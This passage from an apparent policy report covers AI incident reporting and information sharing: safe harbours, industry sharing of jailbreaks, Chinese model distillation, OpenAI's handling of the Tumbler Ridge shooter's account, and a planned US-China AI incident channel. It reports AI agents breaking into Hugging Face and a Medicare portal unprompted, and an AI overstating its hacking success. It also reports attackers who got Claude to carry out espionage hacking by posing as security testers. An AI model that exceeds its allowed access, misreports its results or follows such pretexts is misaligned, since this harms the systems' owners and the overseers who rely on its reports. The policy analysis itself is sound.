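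The European code states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing", so a company that is unsure whether it must report can file without conceding that it broke the law. But this clause does not stop anyone from using the facts in the report. Matias and Zhang say New York's law gives some companies an incentive not to report at all, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

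GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours to encourage early reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, goes further and suggests protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also proposes that developers in a voluntary scheme pay a kind of bond in advance and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Unlike a safe harbour, the bond would give developers a positive reason to report.

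A broad safe harbour could be unfair to victims. If OpenAI could escape liability for a break-in by reporting it, Hugging Face would have to pay for the repairs. A better rule would protect the report but not the conduct it describes, so Hugging Face could still sue using evidence from its own servers. American aviation rules similarly exclude accidents and crimes from protection. Wei and Heim suggest one system for learning from incidents and an entirely separate one for holding companies to account. A near miss like the one in May could then go into the first system, and a break-in at another company into the second.

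A safe harbour also applies only in the jurisdiction that grants it. A promise by California not to use a report against OpenAI would not bind a prosecutor in Kenya or Australia, so a company may be less candid if it expects the full report to be shared abroad. Officials could reduce this conflict between candour and sharing by sending the victim's country a shorter warning with the name of the affected system, the time the agent entered and a list of what it touched. The platform in Nairobi needs those facts to protect itself, but it doesn't need to know which engineer in San Francisco ignored an alert.

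## How AI companies share intelligence on misuse

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal without anyone asking them to. In misuse cases, a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, and few laws outside China require the developer to tell anyone. The company largely decides for itself whether to ban the account, warn the victims, call the police, alert its competitors or publish its findings, and in which countries to do so.

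### The espionage campaign that Anthropic found

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's roughly 30 targets, spread across several countries, included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The operators persuaded Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the hacking by itself.

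During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also told other companies in the industry, but has not said when. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic detected it.

If a company bans an account immediately, it stops the attack but alerts the attacker. If it waits, it may learn who else is in danger, but the attacker carries on. By banning accounts one at a time, Anthropic protected the targets sooner, but the group may have realised it should move to another company's model. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it needed other developers to look for the same people on their own services.

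An AI company can give victims unusually exact warnings, because its logs may show which passwords and files an attacker stole. But Claude sometimes exaggerated its success to the attackers, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic would therefore have had to check that an apparent break-in was real before telling anyone about it.

Anthropic has not published how many of the 30 targets it notified, or which authorities it informed, so a targeted government agency may have heard from Anthropic, from the American government or from nobody. The public report describes the attackers' methods but contains no server addresses or malware samples that other organisations could use to search their own networks. Security teams usually share such details privately, often under a Traffic Light Protocol label.

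If Anthropic's account is right, some victims heard about the attacks within ten days, whereas OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia. The companies' incentives probably explain part of the difference. Anthropic could present itself as the company that had caught the spies, while OpenAI had to admit that its own agent had broken in. Anthropic also used its report to argue that Claude's hacking skills make it valuable to defenders.

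AI companies now routinely publish reports on misuse. A malware catalogue run by a German research institute links 37 of Anthropic's codes for attackers to a report that the company published in September 2026. Attackers can read these reports too, which is a good reason to send the most useful details through a private channel.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, runs the main private channel between AI developers. On 28 March 2025 it announced that all its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about frontier AI. According to the announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary and concerns major risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological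 and nuclear weapons. The messages in the last column below are hypothetical.

| Category | What it covers | A possible message |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws in a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past its safeguards) and poisoned training data | "This wording makes our model answer questions about nerve agents. Try it on yours." |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them | "Someone using these servers is trying to steal our model's weights." |
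| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking or acting autonomously | "Our new model can find flaws in power-station software." |

The espionage campaign falls under the agreement because the group manipulated a frontier model to carry out advanced cyberattacks. Many other kinds of misuse fall outside it. For example, a man who asks a chatbot how to attack his former workplace is neither attacking the model nor planning harm on the scale the agreement covers. If one company bans him, the published terms do not provide for that company to warn the others.

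Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat reports. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that, since the agreement, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate scientist or from someone building a weapon.

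The Forum did not say how many warnings its members had sent, how quickly they sent them, or what any recipient had changed as a result, so its claim that the exchange has "supported firms' efforts" to improve safety is hard to check. It could publish a yearly count of warnings and the typical time between discovery and delivery without revealing anyone's secrets.

Competing AI companies have good reasons to be careful about what they tell each other. Describing what an unreleased model can do might also reveal how the model was trained and when its developer plans to sell it. Antitrust law forbids competitors to coordinate their prices or products, and regulators could suspect that regular exchanges help them do so. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act exempts the exchange of cyber threat data from antitrust law, but a prompt that extracts advice about nerve agents may not qualify.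 The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

Governments do not automatically receive what members of the Frontier Model Forum share with each other. The Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

### What developers and authorities elsewhere receive

All six companies that signed the agreement are American. Their foreign subsidiaries, such as Google DeepMind in London, may benefit, but in 2025 the Forum restricted sharing to member firms. If Google discovers a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models, it can tell OpenAI privately the same day. Mistral in Paris and DeepSeek in Hangzhou have no right to hear about it and may have to wait until somebody publishes it. Meanwhile, a person looking for help with a weapon can switch to Mistral's or DeepSeek's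 models. The delay matters particularly for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot repair copies already on other people's computers.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It did not name any or say whether they could be foreign. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists updates up to May 2026, and none announces that a non-member has joined. The Forum also hopes to build more channels to governments.

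Foreign authorities can also learn about misuse in other ways. The EU's AI Office receives serious incident reports from developers, though many cases of misuse fall below the threshold for reporting. A voluntary guide from CISA (2025) covers sharing information about AI security incidents with companies, other agencies and international partners. An ally can therefore hear about misuse from CISA if the developer has told CISA and the agency has staff available to pass the information on.

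Anthropic could hardly give the Chinese government technical evidence about hackers that Anthropic accuses it of sponsoring. There is much less reason to withhold information when a criminal gang uses an American model to rob Chinese hospitals, but neither the Forum nor Anthropic has described a way to warn China in such cases.

### Intelligence about Chinese copying of models

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). The companies planned to detect the copying together and report on it publicly. The article comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security think tank that wants such cooperation to go further.

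AI companies' main concern is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can transfer much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost, without breaking into any systems. OpenAI and Microsoft accused DeepSeek of distillation after it released its R1 model in January 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of it in February 2026.

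Distillation fits the wording of the Forum's agreement better than its purpose. A company that used false accounts to collect answers from a rival's model would arguably be gaining unauthorised access to it, which the agreement classes among "threats". But the Forum had described its sharing as "narrowly scoped" to major security and safety risks, and a cheap Chinese chatbot that imitates Claude mainly threatens Anthropic's revenue. FDD explicitly raises this business risk, noting that many top Chinese models are free or cost less than American ones.

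A copied model can also be dangerous because it may acquire the original's skill at hacking or biology without the safeguards. Once the copier offers it for download, nobody can recall it. Some information about copying therefore belongs in a safety channel. Developers and governments in every country could use evidence that a copied model will help design a weapon, whereas companies that exchange lists of suspicious customers to block are mostly protecting their products.

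Sharing lists of customers also creates a greater antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said companies could generally share cybersecurity information without breaking antitrust law, but they made an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices. FDD thinks sharing information about distillation could fall under this exception, because the companies may need to exchange a lot of data about their users. It wants the two agencies to issue new guidance and Congress to amend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to clearly cover AI companies.

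The April plan therefore gives a safety channel a commercial purpose, and FDD's proposal to involve the federal government more closely would add a national one. American companies are entitled to defend their work, but it will be harder for them to admit a Chinese developer to a channel they also use to investigate Chinese developers. They could reduce the problem by handling copying in a separate exchange with its own staff and members. A company excluded from that exchange could then still receive warnings about dangerous jailbreaks through the safety channel.

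### The planned American centre

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), modelled on the associations through which banks, hospitals and other industries exchange threat intelligence. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House cyber director's office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

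The government does not appear to have opened the centre yet. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be complete, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). FDD was still urging the administration to speed up in April.

In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about security flaws (*US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, Claims Journal, 2026). On 12 November its AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which draws on a Reuters story. Yet the administration had left CISA, the US cybersecurity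 agency, out of public discussions about the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who think the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without the agency.

Companies may also hesitate to speak freely. The Department of Homeland Security has replaced the advisory council it closed in 2025, but without the liability protection its members had, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Executives had relied on that protection to discuss attacks in front of competitors and regulators.

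Some in the industry doubt that AI needs a separate centre. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing associations. IT-ISAC is one of them and would gain from that choice, but a bank needs much the same warning about a fraudulent email whether AI or a person wrote it, and it already has somewhere to get that warning. A new centre would be more useful for problems that only AI developers can fix, such as jailbreaks. Whether a warning went to a new centre or an existing association, that body's first duty would be to American companies, and a power company in Portugal would still need someone to forward the warning.

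### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

When a company finds a user who may be about to hurt someone, it has to decide whether to tell the police, who may be in another country. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

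On 10 February 2026 the user, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local school, and finally herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts 27 wounded. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting, and the ban became public on 20 February.

OpenAI said it did not alert the police because the case fell short of its own threshold, and it did not cite any law that prevented it from telling foreign police. Its vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that human reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" when they examined the account (O'Leary, 2026). Some employees had disagreed and wanted to alert the police, according to Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*. OpenAI had also worried about "over-enforcement", such as police arriving unannounced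 at a young person's door (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy).

After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI found it only after the attacker's name became public. The company has a system to catch banned users who return, but evidently it missed her. Police in British Columbia had no reason to look for a second account, since nobody had told them about the first.

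Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned afterwards that the government would make changes itself if the company did not make them very quickly (Daily Sabah, *Canada warns OpenAI to boost safety or face gov't action*). The Senate of Canada's record of debates mentions demands for a direct contact with the RCMP and for local support for distressed users. In March, the government also demanded that OpenAI review flagged ChatGPT messages again (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

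| What Canada wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Better rules for telling the police | Said it had made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the account it had banned |
| A direct contact between OpenAI and the RCMP | Promised to set one up |
| Local help for users in distress | Promised to direct users to services in their own country or region |
| A second look at every message flagged in the past year | Did not specifically confirm that it would |

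Under the new criteria, OpenAI may refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a weapon and a time, if there may still be a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun to revise its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests some of the work came before the shooting. If OpenAI was already using the looser criteria by then, reviewing old bans could have led it to report this account to the RCMP in time, so the demand to reconsider old cases was probably the most useful one. The minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI had agreed to it, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson did not confirm this.

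A direct contact with the RCMP would make a referral faster, but it would have made no difference in June 2025, because OpenAI had decided not to refer the case.

In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Michigan Public, 2026). Families of seven victims sued in California that month, and 30 people who had been at the school filed suit on 2 September. The September complaints allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the RCMP and that the department that handles public relations overruled the team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the department's head was involved or that public relations affected the decision.

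British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). That is uncertain, because the police would have needed grounds to act on conversations that were eight months old by the time of the attack. Canadian officials are also having trouble getting records from the company. The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and in October OpenAI asked a court there to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

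### The dispute over a lower threshold

Giansante argues that AI companies should have a legal duty to report dangerous users, as banks must report suspicious transactions and health professionals must report some dangerous patients. A company that sets its own reporting threshold faces no penalty for setting it too high. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, also favours reports like those that banks file.

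Opponents answer that a chatbot's records are far more intimate than a bank's. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a low reporting threshold would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could expose innocent people to police investigations. He adds that the same reasoning would apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online.

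Simple arithmetic supports part of this objection. If five of a chatbot's ten million Canadian users were planning an attack, and the company's reviewers caught all five but wrongly reported one in every 10,000 of the others, the police would receive about 1,000 false reports, or 200 for each real one. Mike German, a former FBI agent, says in The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) that police can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable". The people wrongly reported would probably include novelists, frightened teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts, and some might stop asking for help.

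Yahoo's head of security raises a constitutional problem in the same article. If the US government required companies to search for dangerous users, courts might treat the companies as government agents and their searches as unreasonable. The government could avoid some of this problem by requiring companies to report only what they had already found, as American law does for child abuse material. But a company could then reduce its legal risk by looking less carefully.

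Geist would instead require companies to publish their standards for contacting the police and the number of referrals they make each year. If the standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. Publishing the standards would not have led OpenAI to refer this account to the RCMP, but it would have let Canadians object to the company's threshold before the shooting. Figures for each country would be more useful than a total, which would not show whether companies treated foreign police differently from American ones.

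Canada's government has so far chosen an approach closer to Geist's. On 10 June it introduced Bill C-34, which would make chatbot companies publish safety plans with risk assessments and statistics. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a person available immediately. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that the bill relies on disclosure rather than a duty to report incidents, and that its provisions might take years to come into force. Even then, a company in San Francisco could lawfully ban a Canadian user for planning violence without calling the RCMP.

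## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

The American companies in the Frontier Model Forum have not published any way to warn China when one of their models causes harm there. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments said they would set up their own channel for AI incidents. By mid-November, they had not published a start date, a procedure or a definition of an incident.

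### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In May 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*).

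US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a warning system at talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent told reporters that it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He did not explain how the system would work. China's official account of the talks mentioned AI but not his proposal.

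At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced an agreement to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to establish a channel for incidents. The United States announced it late on 25 September and China the next day. But on 3 October, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent still "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it. The presidents had apparently agreed to have a channel and left their officials to work out what it would carry.

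Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). He said he expected the two countries to alert each other promptly to serious incidents and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Treasury published his remarks, which gave no start date and no details of how either side would handle an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

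Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks, while Trump opposed global rules that could stifle the technology. China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden about nuclear weapons, but it does not specify whom to contact after an accident.

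The governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether officials held one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The American and Chinese wording

The two announcements are nearly identical, but the White House described a channel for "SI incidents" and China described one for "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use its term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The two terms may cover the same technology, but an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident could argue that an ordinary commercial chatbot is not a super intelligence.

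The Americans have also described the scope differently at different times. In September Bessent spoke of threats to national security, the joint announcements had no such limit, and in November he spoke of serious incidents involving each country's own models. The November description poorly fits models that anyone can download. Bessent told Axios that Chinese models of this kind are 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and lack guardrails. If a gang in Brazil ran one on rented computers and used it to attack a hospital in Ohio, the incident would involve a Chinese model, but Beijing might know nothing about it.

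The negotiators kept the most contentious subject out of the talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, a subject China has long wanted to reopen. This has probably helped, since the leaders still met in Shenzhen even though the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days earlier, on 16 November. The US government has also not offered to slow AI development.

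Military communication has a separate channel. The US and Chinese armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. But when an AI agent breaks into a network, the victim may not know for days whether a company, a criminal or an army was running it, so the staff of each channel would need to be able to pass a message to the other.

### What a notice would have to specify

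Suppose an American company is training an agent to answer questions about electricity prices, and the agent breaks into the control network of a grid operator in Chengdu. The operator's engineers see someone using American servers to explore the switches that cut off power to a city, which is much the same as what they would see if the US military were preparing for a war.

The Chinese government would want to know quickly whether this was an attack. An American notice would help only if the two sides had already settled six things. The middle column below gives one possible answer to each. The last column reflects Bessent's remarks and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), which reviewed the public statements.

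| Question | A workable answer | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Which events require a notice? | An AI system has entered or disrupted a government network or critical infrastructure in the other country, whether or not anyone intended it | Only that incidents must be "serious" |
| Who sends and receives it? | A named office in each capital, with staff on duty at all hours who can act without waiting for a minister | Nothing |
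| How fast? | Within a few hours of the government learning of the event, with corrections later | Only that notices should be prompt |
| What must it contain? | The system affected, the time of entry, whether the agent is still active, and what the sender is doing to stop it | Nothing |
| How does the recipient know it is genuine? | A dedicated encrypted line, regular test messages and a second way to confirm | Nothing |
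| Does silence break the agreement? | Yes, if the government knew of the event or ignored a question about it | Nothing |

The threshold for notifying the other country is the hardest term to agree on. If it covered every unauthorized login by an AI agent, the two offices would exchange so many notices that staff might stop reading them carefully. A threshold that required deaths or a blackout would leave a grid operator in Chengdu without warning while the agent was still exploring its systems. A threshold based on which systems the agent entered would be easier to apply during an incident than one based on harm, because the extent of the harm usually becomes clear later.

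The contents of the notice also involve a trade-off. The operator needs to know which machines the agent touched, but not how the company trained the agent. If the agent got in through an unknown flaw in widely used equipment, the notice would also reveal that flaw to the Chinese government, which already requires companies to report such flaws within 48 hours. The Americans could reduce, but not eliminate, this danger by telling the manufacturer at the same time.

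Authentication proves that a message came from the right office, but the message could still be false, so the recipient must compare it with its own records. The Chengdu operator could check whether its logs matched the times in the American notice.

Any rule about when silence violates the agreement has to allow for incidents a government doesn't know about. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had breached the Australian Medicare portal, and the US government could not have warned anyone during that time. If every missing notice counted as a violation, China could accuse the United States of hiding an accident that no American official knew about. But some silences must still count as violations, or a government could ignore the channel whenever a notice would be embarrassing.

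A duty to answer questions would solve part of this problem. If the victim noticed the attack first, as Hugging Face did, its government should be able to send the other government the times and server addresses and ask, "Is this yours?" The other government would have to reply within hours, even if only to say that it was checking with its companies.

American officials could then contact OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other large developers, but would need their cooperation. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, sees the lack of private-sector involvement as a key gap in the plan (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

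*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, written by Godek and Elmgren for the think tank IAPS, proposes bringing company representatives and technical officials into the talks. It calls for a standing body to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. The reviews could be especially useful. After a false alarm, for instance, the two sides could find out why a duty officer in Beijing had misunderstood a message.

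### Earlier channels between rivals

Rival governments have been building emergency channels since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Some of these channels only provide a connection, while others also require governments to send information.

| Channel | What it required | Whether anyone used it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Each side had to keep the line working and deliver messages promptly to its leader | Yes, in the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 and in other crises |
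| US–Russia cyber link, 2013 | Offices staffed day and night would exchange questions and notices about serious cyber incidents; a separate phone line connected senior officials | Yes; in October 2016 the United States used it to warn Russia about election hacking |
| US–China cyber agreement, 2015 | Each side had to answer requests for help with malicious cyber activity promptly, and ministers would meet twice a year; a hotline was for disputes about the requests | Ministers met three times by the end of 2016; neither side has published how often it used the hotline |
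| US–China military phone links, since 2008 | A connection between defence officials, with no duty to answer | Sometimes, but China has refused calls during crises |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A state must notify countries that an accident may affect | Japan reported the Fukushima accident in 2011, but no country gave notice of a radioactive release in 2017 |

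The Washington–Moscow hotline was a teleprinter link, because officials feared that people would mishear or misinterpret a phone call. Operators sent test messages every hour. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. An American notice about the agent in Chengdu would likewise help prevent China from misreading American intentions.

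The hotline agreement didn't oblige either country to send such a message. Eight years later, a 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents but no similar duty to report them.

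The 2013 link used the centres through which the United States and Russia already exchanged notices about missiles, so it had trained staff from the start. It delivered the American warning in 2016 but did not resolve the dispute over the hacking, which Russia denied.

The record of the 2015 agreement is mixed. China and the United States also promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American businesses over the following year, although one, FireEye, found that the decline had begun before the agreement. The ministers' meetings ended in that form under the first Trump administration, and in 2018 American officials accused China of breaking its promise. A channel that depends on regular meetings can disappear when a new government is not interested in it, as the Geneva dialogue on AI later did.

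The most relevant warning comes from the military phone calls. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, saying the United States had not created the proper atmosphere. The phone was working, but China treated a conversation as something the United States had to earn, while the Americans saw it as a way to keep a dispute from getting worse.

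Godek and Elmgren's model is a different US–China arrangement, the 1998 agreement under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea. They credit its narrow scope and regular meetings for its long life. Even so, China suspended the meetings in August 2022 to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. An AI channel could be suspended for similar reasons, perhaps just when it was needed. Automatic notices between duty officers would be easier to keep going than meetings, because the two governments would not have to be seen meeting.

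The nuclear convention is the only one of the five that many countries share, and it specifies the contents of a notice in the most detail. The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months after the accident. A state must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then supply details such as the probable cause, the weather and the expected path of the radiation. Each member names a point of contact.

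The duty applies only if the accident has released or may release radiation across a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report voluntarily. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was responsible. The levels in Europe were harmless, so the duty may not have applied. Still, the convention did not lead to a notice, even though it clearly lists what a notice should contain and has a contact in every capital.

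Other countries could at least measure the ruthenium and work out roughly where it had come from. An intrusion by an AI agent also leaves traces, but an attacker can route it through rented servers in several countries, and the agent may delete its own records. A government that stayed silent about an AI incident would therefore be harder to catch, which makes a duty to answer questions more important.

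### Whether the channel would prevent a crisis

Supporters of the channel mainly argue that an accident can look like an attack. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that governments that deeply distrust each other could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. Sun Chenghao, a researcher there, argues that the two countries need only recognise that they share certain vulnerabilities, not trust each other first. He wants designated points of contact, emergency procedures and a classification of incidents, so that officials can establish facts and intentions early.

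Some Americans agree. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the US and Chinese governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis begins. The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, thinks talks about losing control of advanced models are urgent because of recent incidents with rogue AI agents.

Neither government is publicly known to have mistaken a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other, so the danger is still a prediction, though a reasonable one. OpenAI publicly identified its agents five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform, Chinese officials could have spent those five days wondering whether American intelligence was responsible.

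The channel could also help with less serious problems. Brown reports that Bessent cited an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Bessent thought the incident helped convince Beijing that the technology was powerful. An American company therefore had information that Chinese officials needed, and a routine channel would give such a company somewhere to send a warning.

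A government could use false notices as cover. If Chinese spies broke into an American laboratory and the Americans noticed, Beijing could report that a university's AI agent had malfunctioned, and the Americans might delay retaliating while the spies finished copying files. A notice should therefore never count as proof of innocence, and the recipient should be free to expel the intruder and investigate as usual. Governments would also have some reason to be truthful, because being caught lying would make their later, honest notices less believable.

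Either side could also use the channel to gather intelligence. If China asked about an intrusion, it would reveal what it had detected, and the United States' answer might reveal what an unreleased model could do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and warns that distrust could hinder even those, according to EconoTimes. His approach would work for a notice that lists affected servers and times, but it would be harder to follow in a review of why the accident happened, from which Godek and Elmgren hope the two sides would learn most.

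Harjani thinks the channel is an easily achievable way to build confidence, but he questions whether the governments will use it effectively and expects companies on both sides to keep competing as before. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

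For now, critics who call the channel symbolic have the stronger case, since nobody has shown that a message sent through it would reach anyone. The governments could easily answer them by naming the two offices, exchanging a test message every day and practising with an invented incident, all without revealing anything about their models. A missed test would show within a day that the channel had failed, whereas an untested phone line can be useless for years before anyone finds out.

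### Warnings for other countries

The whole world would benefit if the channel kept the United States and China from fighting over a misunderstanding, but a third country would get no warning from it. Suppose the agent that entered the grid operator's network in Chengdu also entered the network of a dam in Laos. The Americans would notify Beijing under the agreement, and the Chinese engineers would lock the agent out that morning. Neither government has promised to tell Laos, so the dam's operators might not discover the intrusion until the gates opened.

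The nuclear convention handles this better because a state must notify every country that an accident may affect, and the International Atomic Energy Agency passes the information to its members. The United States and China could add a similar rule. The sender would label each notice to show what the recipient may pass on, as computer emergency response teams do. By default, either side could give a third country the affected system's address and the time of entry. Without such a rule, Beijing might reasonably treat the whole notice as a diplomatic secret and keep it from Laos.

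Politics makes even this modest step difficult. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said on 28 September that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). An American negotiator might resist sending notices to an international office, even though forwarding a warning to Laos would not amount to governance.

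George Chen, a partner at the consultancy the Asia Group, thinks other countries may follow the American and Chinese example (ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). Twenty countries would have to negotiate 190 agreements to give every pair its own channel, and smaller countries would struggle to staff 19 channels each. They would need only 20 connections if they all used one office that forwarded warnings.

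## Proposals for a shared international reporting system

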